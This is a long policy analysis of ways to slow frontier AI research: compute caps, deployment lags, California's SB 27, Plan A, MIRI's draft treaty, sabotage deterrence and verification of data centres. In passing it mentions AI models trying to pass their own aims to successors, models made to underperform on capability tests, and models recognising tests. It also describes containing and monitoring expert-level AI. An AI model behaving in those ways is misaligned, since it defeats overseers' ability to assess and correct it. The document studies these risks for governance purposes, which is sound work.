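Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add about a year before an intelligence explosion, the period of very fast progress that could follow once AI does most AI research. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

Going from 64% to 15% leaves the company with less than a quarter of its research compute, but progress would not become four times slower. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses the AI Futures Project's model to work out the relationship. With a tenth of the compute, progress becomes about 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. This happens in three stages:

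1. Progress first slows by the full factor of ten, because training runs, experiments and automated researchers all get a tenth of the compute.
2. Research into better methods slows by less than that, since people can give up their least useful experiments first. Each improvement makes the remaining compute go further, so progress partly recovers.
3. It does not recover completely. A company with less compute needs better methods to reach the same level of capability, and each improvement is harder to find than the last.

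If compute falls by a factor of *k*, the model's equations make progress slower by a factor of

*k*^[(α + β)/(1 + β)]

where α measures how strongly research effort depends on compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When β is very large, progress slows by the full factor *k*. When β is close to zero, it slows only as much as research effort does.

The same relationship gives rough results for other caps. The table assumes that the company starts at 64%, its total compute stays constant, and an intelligence explosion would otherwise be six months away.

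| Share allowed for capability research | Compute falls by a factor of | Progress slows by a factor of | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2 | 1.7 (1.5 to 1.9) | 4 months |
| 19% | 3.4 | 2.6 (1.9 to 3.0) | 9 months |
| 15% | 4.3 | 3.1 (2.2 to 3.7) | 13 months |
| 6.4% | 10 | 6 (3.5 to 8) | 30 months |

So a year is a reasonable estimate of the time a cap would gain if the intelligence explosion comes in mid-2027. Lifland and colleagues each give a median date for a superhuman AI researcher. The earliest is May 2027, and the others are later that year. If all these dates are too early, the cap would have longer to work and would gain more time.

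The assumption of constant compute matters a lot. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, 15% of it will equal 64% of the original total after about 13 months. The delay already gained would remain, but officials would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold research at the reduced level.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. This suggests that a cap set at a fixed percentage of compute would set AI back once but leave its later pace unchanged. However, the model assumes that AI research cannot speed itself up through better software alone, and the AI Futures Project fears that it can.

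### Limiting inputs or judging safety

Amodei's fifth principle would stop a model that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland thinks compute caps are more promising. Both approaches slow development, but a cap, unlike Amodei's rule, applies without anyone having to judge whether a model is safe.

In August the AI Futures Project itself judged a well-run risk ceiling to be ideal. Lifland and colleagues gave two good reasons for preferring it to a fixed compute cap. A fixed cap slows progress mostly early on, when models are weaker, but extra time is more useful later, when the risks are higher and more capable AI can help with safety research. A cap also gives a company no reason to choose a safer method over a faster one. Suppose a company catches its model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor. Slowing down would help, but the company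 should stop using that model until it has fixed the problem. Unlike a compute cap, a risk ceiling would push the company to do that.

By December the group was arguing that safety cases were the wrong way to slow AI for now. Lifland's main worry is that people will inevitably dispute each judgement, given the present state of the science of risk assessment. Part of the difficulty, according to *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, is that reaching an 80% chance of safety may be much easier than becoming very confident of it. To go from a 20% risk to 1%, an assessor would need evidence about 25 times as likely to appear if the model were safe as if it were dangerous, and a test that the model might recognise as a test cannot provide that.

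The lenient assessors and hostile officials discussed earlier can also misuse a rule that depends on their judgement. A percentage cap that applies to every frontier company is harder to misuse.

A cap is the better main rule at present because officials can enforce it without having to determine how dangerous each model is. But it is a poor defence against a model that has already misbehaved. Lifland accepts that the government should also be able to block such a model, since he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks of their work.

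### Caps and waiting periods compared

The two rules the group likes best have different strengths:

| | Compute cap | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| When it slows research most | Straight away | Later, when new models improve quickly |
| Estimated delay | About a year, for a 15% cap | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, for 60 to 90 days |
| What auditors must establish | How much compute went to capability research | Whether a new model helped with AI research |
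| Easiest ways round it | Mislabel research, leave out chips, buy more chips | Dispute when training ended, make many small improvements |

The delays are not strictly comparable, because they refer to slightly different milestones. But the difference is large enough that a strict cap would probably delay progress much more than the waiting period Amodei recommends, though a longer waiting period would reduce the difference.

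Waiting periods are somewhat easier to check than caps, because an auditor who finds a new model writing code for even one training experiment has found a violation. To check a cap, an auditor must measure the share of a company's compute that goes to AI research over a whole year. Under either rule, auditors must decide what counts as AI research, and a company could get around the rule by letting a small firm do the research and then buying the results.

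In August the group advised governments to choose between minimum shares and a bar on recent models. Its members now think a cap and a waiting period work well together, because the cap gains time immediately and the waiting period slows the later stages. A bill in California would impose both.

### California's SB 27

California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is one of the bill's sponsors. The bill is only a proposal, and the legislature will not begin its session in earnest until 4 January, according to White (2026), in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

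The bill's main limits apply to a "very large frontier developer". This means a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting both compute and staff. From 1 April 2027, such a company would face two limits:

- **A compute cap.** It could spend no more than a set percentage of its compute on frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research.
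- **A deployment lag.** For a set time after the last change to a frontier model's weights, it could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research.

The bill leaves both numbers blank, and they will largely determine how much it achieves. Its lag is broader than Amodei's waiting period in that any change to the weights restarts it, so a company could not avoid the lag by making many small improvements.

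Companies would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between research, customers and reducing risk, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). From July, the state's Office of Emergency Services could limit progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of worldwide revenue if that is higher, but the bill also leaves this percentage blank.

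Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill and think that, "quite optimistically", it might gain a year or so. They are not neutral, since they have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but they have also published a long list of the bill's faults.

The most serious loophole is an exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If better methods make training compute ten times as effective each year, roughly the pace the group's modelling assumes, a new model just under the limit would match a year-old model trained with almost 10^26 FLOP. Researchers could use the new model immediately because it is exempt, which would defeat much of the purpose of the lag. The exemption might also let them avoid the cap. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or rewriting it.

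Verification would also start too late. Independent checks of the compute reports would not become compulsory until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap began, and until then the regulator could not audit companies itself. If AI research becomes fully automatic in 2027, as the group expects, companies would be reporting on themselves during the period the cap is meant to control. The bill also lets each company choose how to count its operations, so a company with several kinds of chip could pick the method that makes its research look smallest.

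A second California bill, AB 1, would cover part of what a cap misses. It would put state-assigned evaluators inside large developers and let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to stop training, using or releasing a dangerous model.

### Objections from industry and sceptics

Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed the California bills. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about limiting research to a fraction of compute. One good reason to worry is that such a limit favours larger companies. Under a 15% cap, a company with 5 million chips could use 750,000 for research, but a company with 1 million could use only 150,000. A laboratory with no products to sell would also have little use for the other 85% of its chips.

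*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* suggests a hard limit on a company's total research compute, a rising tax on use below that limit, and a cap on individual training runs in case a company hid some of its research. Under this design, a company could not raise its allowance by buying more chips. But officials would have to choose the right amount of compute and revise it as methods improved.

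David Sacks, Trump's adviser, objected in October to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a federal draft written by Anthropic. He warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This is a weak objection to SB 27, because few startups spend a billion dollars a year on frontier research. The bill's threshold is more likely to miss companies it should cover.

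China is a harder problem, because a domestic cap would use up some of the American lead. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China is about 4 to 8 months behind, but would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because it relies heavily on copying American models and methods. If China progressed steadily at the pace American companies had before the cap, and those companies slowed to a third of that pace instead of stopping, China would catch up in about 18 months. That allows a one-year delay but not a much longer one, and the government would have to watch Chinese progress closely. The cap would protect the lead better if companies also used the time to stop China from stealing their models.

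A company might also move its research out of California, which would be a good argument for a federal rule. A company that moved to another country would still need huge data centres and a supply of advanced chips. The bipartisan House draft described earlier, which would override state laws on AI model development for three years, could also block SB 27 if Congress passed it in that form.

A federal cap would face legal obstacles. One reader of the AI Futures Project's August proposal argued that no existing statute lets the president ration research compute, and that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. The first reader is probably right about normal conditions, since even the law that followed the collapse of Enron took about eight months. Such delays are a strong reason to draft the legislation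 before an emergency, and they make a state bill with its own starting date more attractive, despite its faults.

Companies would be tempted to mislabel capability experiments as safety research, or to train on answers supposedly produced for customers. Publishing the safety work reduces the first temptation, and auditors could use Larsen and Dean's logs to look for the second kind of cheating. Some cheating would remain, but the policy could still work. If a company with a 15% cap secretly used another 5%, its research compute would still be less than a third of what the example company used before.

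Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. A company with less compute has more reason to look for efficient methods that it previously neglected. Some of those methods may also work at larger scales, so progress could jump when the cap ends. The estimates above allow for better methods but could understate how hard companies would look for them. Lifland and colleagues propose that auditors measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and tighten the cap if progress remains too fast. This is sensible, although companies might try to make their models do badly on the tests.

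The US think tank IFP doubts that governments should slow AI research yet. In August 2026 it argued that a slowdown could delay benefits and that the evidence of faster progress was mixed, since Epoch AI's benchmarks then showed no recent acceleration. IFP would first identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to shift computing power to customers, new applications or safety.

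IFP's plan would end with much the same reallocation as Larsen and Dean's, but it would wait for a threshold and rely on incentives. The case for waiting has weakened since August, now that METR has found a clear acceleration. Thresholds also work only if people notice in time that a company has crossed one, and Anthropic admits it might not notice. Companies could at least begin the audited disclosures now. These would be far less burdensome than a cap and would give officials a much better chance of seeing when a cap was necessary.

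## Slowing development by international agreement

An American limit on AI research can last only as long as the American lead does. A longer slowdown would require China to slow down too, and each government would want to check that the other was complying. A proposal called Plan A would let development continue slowly under joint rules. A draft agreement from MIRI would stop development until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. A third proposal relies on deterrence rather than a treaty, with countries threatening sabotage to hold each other back.

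### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, in *AI 2040*, published Plan A in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, and Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, describe its stages:

| Year | What happens |
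|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China declare their AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause all new training. Existing models keep running. |
| 2030 | Research restarts in public, and most other countries have joined. |
| 2030–2035 | Companies train stronger models, up to a ceiling that both governments raise together. |
| 2035 | AI matches top human experts in every field, and work on greater capabilities pauses. |
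| 2035–2040 | These expert-level systems work on alignment under guard. |
| 2040 | Regulators begin to allow progress towards superintelligence. |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explains its reasoning in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies would publish almost everything about how they train their models, including activity logs from the data centres that do the training, but would keep the models' weights and their customers' conversations private. Rival companies and foreign scientists could then spot a dangerous experiment within days, whereas an auditor who visits monthly might miss it. The leading companies would also lose most of their secrets, so dozens of others could catch up and no single company or country would control the best AI.

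During the 2035 pause, safety would depend more on containment than on alignment. The AI systems would run in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AI from other companies and countries would monitor them. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the pause would come before one is built.

He also explains why the plan does not allow fifty years. Arms control agreements tend to break down (the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years), chips and algorithms keep improving, and a secret project with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors could not trace might eventually succeed. The AI Futures Project thinks such a project would take more than a decade to succeed.

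Chips would accumulate while AI development was slowed. The plan's figures imply a world total equivalent to about 280 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, around 2029 and 60 billion in 2034, over 200 times as many. If the agreement collapsed in 2034, the race that followed could be far faster than the one it had prevented. Plan A therefore lets each side destroy the other's new data centres. New chips could also be made to need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. Alternatively, the countries could build new data centres where the other could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, though staff would presumably destroy the chips before giving them up.

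Tom Davidson doubts that anyone would carry out this threat. A country that destroyed its rival's chips would lose its own in return, along with much of its economy, so it might let a violation pass. Kokotajlo wants the damage to be severe, because otherwise governments would use the threat in ordinary trade disputes. He thinks they would still act against anything that frightened them enough. That is plausible if one country is openly trying to dominate the other, but less so if an American company announces that it can now build superintelligence with only a small risk. Kokotajlo concedes that other countries might then do nothing and hope for the best. Davidson would instead let algorithms improve but restrict new data centres, because a country that broke the agreement would still need years to build them. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable too, but points out that advances in algorithms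 can't be undone.

The authors do not expect governments to adopt the plan. According to Hamamoto, five of them put the chance of adoption at 3% to 15%. Eli Lifland estimates a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover if the United States attempted Plan A from early 2029, compared with 25% in a race at nearly full speed. These figures are personal judgements, and Lifland is not confident in the exact numbers.

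### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full treaty text for MIRI. A council led by the United States and China would govern it and try to bring in every other country. The limits on training are:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval, inspectors monitor the work, and only approved methods are allowed.
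- Below 10^22 FLOP, no approval is necessary.

The upper limit is roughly a twentieth of the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the limit. The draft would freeze AI development but let people go on using existing models.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a monitored site. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper limit but only a week to reach the lower one. The chip rule therefore makes it hard to evade the prohibition above the upper limit, but does little to enforce the monitoring required above the lower one.

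The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think limits on compute would fail without it. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. (He is also a co-author of the draft.) Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train today. If research continued, it would slip under the limits after:

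| Yearly fall in compute needed | Under 10^24 FLOP | Under 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

Once the model needed less than 10^22 FLOP, someone with 16 uninspected chips could train it in a week. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to enforce the research ban. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, so enforcement would be difficult but not absurd.

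Scher and colleagues reject milder plans mainly because they think nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a superintelligence. A licensing system would leave officials approving models they did not understand. A pause planned for later could come too late, because nobody can predict which training run will produce dangerous abilities. They also doubt that early human-level AI could be trusted to solve alignment, which is what Plan A would use it for. They would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had years of success and agreed on what works.

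Kokotajlo prefers Plan A because he expects a complete halt to break down eventually, and because companies that keep developing AI can stay ahead of a secret project. But he worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous, and says anyone who is really afraid of this should favour shutting development down. The choice between Plan A and a shutdown therefore depends largely on whether officials could recognise a safe system after several years of open research. They seem more likely to be able to do so then than now, but it is still far from certain.

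Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. They also wrote in 2025 that once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train it. Anthropic has since announced that it reached its own threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research. A treaty signed now might therefore need much more intrusive checks than their draft describes.

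### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (who then ran the data company Scale AI) proposed deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argue that if a rival tried to build a superintelligence that could dominate a great power, that power would sabotage the project before it was finished. Since every power knows this, none gains much by racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

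The threats get steadily worse:

1. Spies find out how far a rival's project has got.
2. Hackers or insiders quietly spoil its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks hit the data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks destroy the data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise governments to tell each other about these steps in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Their proposal has an advantage over a treaty because it works through self-interest and nobody has to sign anything.

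The main weakness of deterring AI development by threat of attack is detection. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would have been obvious. Here a country must act before its rival succeeds. It could count the rival's data centres from space, but it could not see a better training method from outside. It may bomb a company that was only improving a chatbot if it acts early, or act too late if it waits for clear evidence.

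An attack on a data centre also could not reliably destroy models that have already been trained, though it could delay the next training run. According to Barnett, the weights of the top downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

Mistakes could also start a war. If there were a 5% chance each year that one side wrongly attacked the other, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 40%. Plan A considers a strategy called Plan B, in which the United States sabotages China's AI to extend its lead. In that scenario, the sabotage spreads from computers to buildings, and by 2031 the president must choose between trusting AI that nobody has properly checked and risking a wider war. Plan B is more aggressive than deterrence, which aims to stop anyone from pulling ahead,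 but a country under attack might not be able to tell the difference.

Deterrence works better as a way to enforce limits that countries have already agreed on. The limits tell each side what would provoke an attack, and inspections reduce the chance of a mistake. Both of the other plans rely on it in this way:

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft | Deterrence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stronger models | Slow, under a rising ceiling | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | Allowed until a rival feels threatened |
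| Research on better methods | Public | Mostly banned for general AI | Unrestricted |
| When superintelligence becomes possible | Around 2040, or later if alignment is unsolved | When experts agree that it is safe | Never specified |
| Last resort | Destroying new chips | Sanctions, then disrupting the project | Sabotage and physical attack |

### What inspectors can see

Inspectors would begin with chips. Only a handful of factories make advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which use enough power to be noticeable.

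Under Plan A, companies that had bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would declare them first. Within a year, officials would account for the chips of every company holding more than about 2,800. They would compare sales records with deliveries, look for undeclared sites in satellite images, and offer money and legal amnesty to people who reported missing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors could start immediately, without new technology, by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive than these inspections.

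Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than they need to run a finished model. As If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article VII*, a draft treaty clause, suggests, inspectors could therefore allow only slow cables between them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a more flexible method:

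1. Devices on the network cables record the data going in and out.
2. The data centre commits to these records with digital fingerprints, so it cannot change them later.
3. Inspectors choose some of the records at random.
4. A separate computer with no outside connection checks whether the declared work would have produced them.

A small random sample can reveal false records. If 1% of the records were false, checking 300 records at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. If only 0.1% were false, the chance would drop to 26%. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Alexander expects the technology to take one to two years to develop, so governments could not wait for a crisis to order it.

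Ideas are much harder to inspect than chips, since an algorithm can fit in a notebook or in somebody's memory. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) identifies two further difficulties. One is that no photograph can prove that there are no secret data centres, although a single photograph can show that one exists. The other is that inspectors might see something valuable to a rival. A country may therefore refuse to open a military site even if it has nothing forbidden there, and its rival will then suspect that it does.

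Hidden chips could also be numerous even if they were a small percentage of the world's total. On Plan A's figures, 1% of the world's compute would be about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in 2029. If one country gathered them in one place, they could do 10^27 FLOP in about four days. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should worry about the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total. MIRI's draft would allow no more than 16 chips to be kept together without monitoring.

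Kokotajlo has a good reply to people who think hidden chips make any agreement pointless. If a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years with 1% of the compute, companies with nearly all of it could probably get there in a few months. The people who most fear cheating should therefore also be the most afraid of the present race. This makes the danger of cheating a weak argument for racing, though it does not prove that an agreement would work.

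### Whether China would agree

Kokotajlo thought in July 2026 that Chinese leaders probably did not take loss of control very seriously and believed that time was on their side. If that is still their view, they have little reason to sign an agreement. He thought they might change their minds after more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, or if they realised that America's advantage in chips would keep it ahead until superintelligence arrived. In the second case, an agreement would offer them a more even outcome than a race they expected to lose.

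It is also unclear how hard China is racing for superintelligence. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI widely in industry and services and were not aiming for human-level general AI. If Chan is right, a limit on the largest training runs would interfere relatively little with those plans, particularly if existing models could keep running. But a government that does not expect superintelligence also sees less need for a treaty about it.

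The American government could be as big an obstacle. Kokotajlo thinks it is probably the less likely of the two to want an agreement, because leaders tend to believe they can manage. President Trump's opposition to robust regulation is consistent with this.

The United States and China would not have to trust each other to agree on a slowdown. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites while preparing for war with each other. AI inspections would cover more privately owned sites, but the principle is the same. The US–China hotline of September 2026 for AI incidents is a small step. It can help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it cannot be used to verify what is happening inside a data centre. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures and write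 joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. Both governments could do this before deciding whether they want a slowdown.

American export controls on chips make an agreement easier by limiting China's own research, which gives the United States more time to respond if China cheats. But they also make an agreement harder by encouraging smuggling. Kokotajlo imagines that both governments want a deal, but China can't account for all its chips because smugglers kept no records, and the United States assumes that China has hidden them. He would therefore either enforce the controls properly or repeal them. Enforcing them seems better for a future agreement, because repeal would spread more chips around the world before anyone was tracking them. Barnett would require new chips to report their location and would encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.

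There is decent evidence that China would not sign a demanding treaty today, but much less about what it would do if the United States offered one, so the claim that China makes agreement impossible is too strong. Kokotajlo now thinks Plan A should have started with American regulation, followed by an invitation to China to match it.

### If the United States slowed first

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the usual argument against being the first country to slow down. It warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to change the balance of power between countries and let governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale, and it concludes that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. If the United States slowed down and China did not, China might be the first to have such systems.

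How soon that could happen depends on how China makes progress. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would take about a year, despite a lead of only 4 to 8 months, because China relies so much on copying. Chinese companies can see which American products succeed, train their models on American models' answers, and perhaps obtain secrets through spies. If American companies paused, there would soon be nothing new to copy. Kokotajlo concludes that slowing American AI is the most effective way to slow Chinese AI.

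Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this into a formula. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

*T* = (1/δ)·ln(1 + *u*)

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is how many times faster the follower's progress from copying is than its own research at the moment the leader stops. The logarithm appears because copying slows down as the gap shrinks. Gan then works backwards from a catch-up time of 12 months. If China is 4 months behind, copying must account for 94% of its progress. If it is 6 months behind, the figure is 80%, and at 8 months it is 58%. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress comes from copying, so these figures only show what the AI Futures Project's estimates imply.

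Kokotajlo's argument holds for short slowdowns but not for an indefinite one. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A one-year pause lowers it to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both do. But after 12 months the follower overtakes a leader that is still paused. A joint pause can continue, and at 24 months it lowers the risk to 7%.

All these results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by preventing it from building an unsafe system. Without that assumption, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79%. A pause that improves safety in only one country may therefore achieve very little, which is a good reason for an agreement to include shared safety research.

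Gan also finds that the type of American rule matters if China keeps racing. A monthly risk ceiling or a waiting period before companies use new models for research can lower the leader's risk but raise the world's, because both slow the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up with very capable AI of its own. Requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of compute for safety and for customers spreads the delay more evenly. This is a modest reason not to rely on Amodei's waiting period alone, though a longer American lead would reduce the problem.

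Models that anyone can download are a separate problem. The best of them are Chinese and trail the leading private models, probably by slightly more than the 4 to 8 months above, since Chinese companies do not publish everything they build. If the gap were eight months, an ability that first appeared in a private model in December 2026 would be free to download in August 2027. Slower progress at the frontier would delay this, but an agreement would also need to limit the publication of weights. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so inspections could not bring a model back under control after its weights were published.

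### How agreements and options weaken with time

Suppose the United States and China do agree to pause. Gan's paper also asks how long such a pause could hold, using a game with four outcomes for each country:

| | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other country fails to respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other country advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch one country cheating in time, the other restarts development and both end up racing. Cheating is worth 1.0 to the cheater in that case and 3.2 if inspectors do not catch it in time. Honesty is at least as good as cheating when the chance of being caught in time is about 32% or more, so inspections can deter cheating even if they are far from perfect.

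Inspectors have less time to detect cheating as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause, even though nobody uses it to build better models. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After a year of honest pausing it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. Inspectors must therefore work faster, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the pause is worth to either country. Matching safety research in both countries extends this limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of inspections extends it to 31.8. If inspections cost twice as much as Gan assumes, the agreement cannot be sustained from the start.

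The exact dates mean little, because Gan's payoffs are illustrative. The model also counts a temporary lead as a victory. With Gan's numbers, a follower that cheated from the start of a 36-month pause would overtake the leader for a while, but the leader would still reach expert-level AI first.

Plan A's pause in 2035 would last five years, well beyond any of these dates, but the comparison is too harsh because Gan assumes that the cheating country secretly uses its whole national programme. Under Plan A, inspectors would watch nearly all of those chips, and only the hidden ones could be used to cheat. In Gan's model, research speed depends on the square root of compute, so a project with 1.5% of its country's chips would do its own research at about 12% of the normal speed. With a six-month lead, the formula above then gives a catch-up time of about 26 months instead of 12. If the project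 could not obtain new chips, the catch-up time would also shrink much less from year to year. Tracking new chips is therefore at least as important to a long pause as sending more inspectors.

Barnett examines what governments could lose before they ever reach an agreement, and how easily they could recover it:

| Ability to recover | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Possible | Companies learn to fool chip monitors or gain too much political influence. Governments refuse inspections. |
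| Difficult | Too many chips spread to unknown places. Developers learn to train models across many small sites. Society comes to depend on AI. |
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms make small computers dangerous. Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model or publishes one. |

He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could greatly help to build a directly harmful one, even if it could do little harm itself. By that standard, the last row may already be getting close as AI research is automated. Training across many sites would also make the rule about slow cables ineffective, and leading companies still publish research on how to do it.

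Barnett recommends acting early because nobody will know in advance when the chance to restrain AI will end. That argument alone could justify almost any restriction at any time. It is much more convincing for the measures he proposes, such as tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing monitors and requiring companies to report new capabilities. These are much less burdensome than a halt, and a government that never wanted a halt could still use them to investigate theft or an accident.

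### Who controls the enforcers

Any of these agreements would give governments more power. MIRI's draft would let them track researchers, forbid some of their work and inspect private computers, under a council that begins with two members. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, with no single world regulator, but the United States and China would still dominate the agreement. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

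Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but think a race would be worse, because they expect it to leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of some nuclear research without having become a dictatorship. This is a strong reply to people who expect superintelligence within a few years. But people who think it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because AI research has many more ordinary uses, so a ban would affect more people doing nothing dangerous.

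Kokotajlo argues that Plan A would make dictatorship less likely. If companies published how they trained their models, it would be much harder for an executive or a president to give an army of AI systems a secret loyalty. Having many companies at the frontier would also prevent any one of them from holding a monopoly. He suggests that a court or a committee of Congress oversee the president's new powers over AI.

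Plan A protects better against hidden loyalties, because scientists anywhere could study the training records, whereas the draft's inspectors would report mainly to governments. But Plan A keeps the data centres that serve customers private, and a government that used AI to spy on its citizens would count as a customer. Kokotajlo would address this with audits that can detect abuse without exposing everyone's conversations, but engineers still have to develop the tools.
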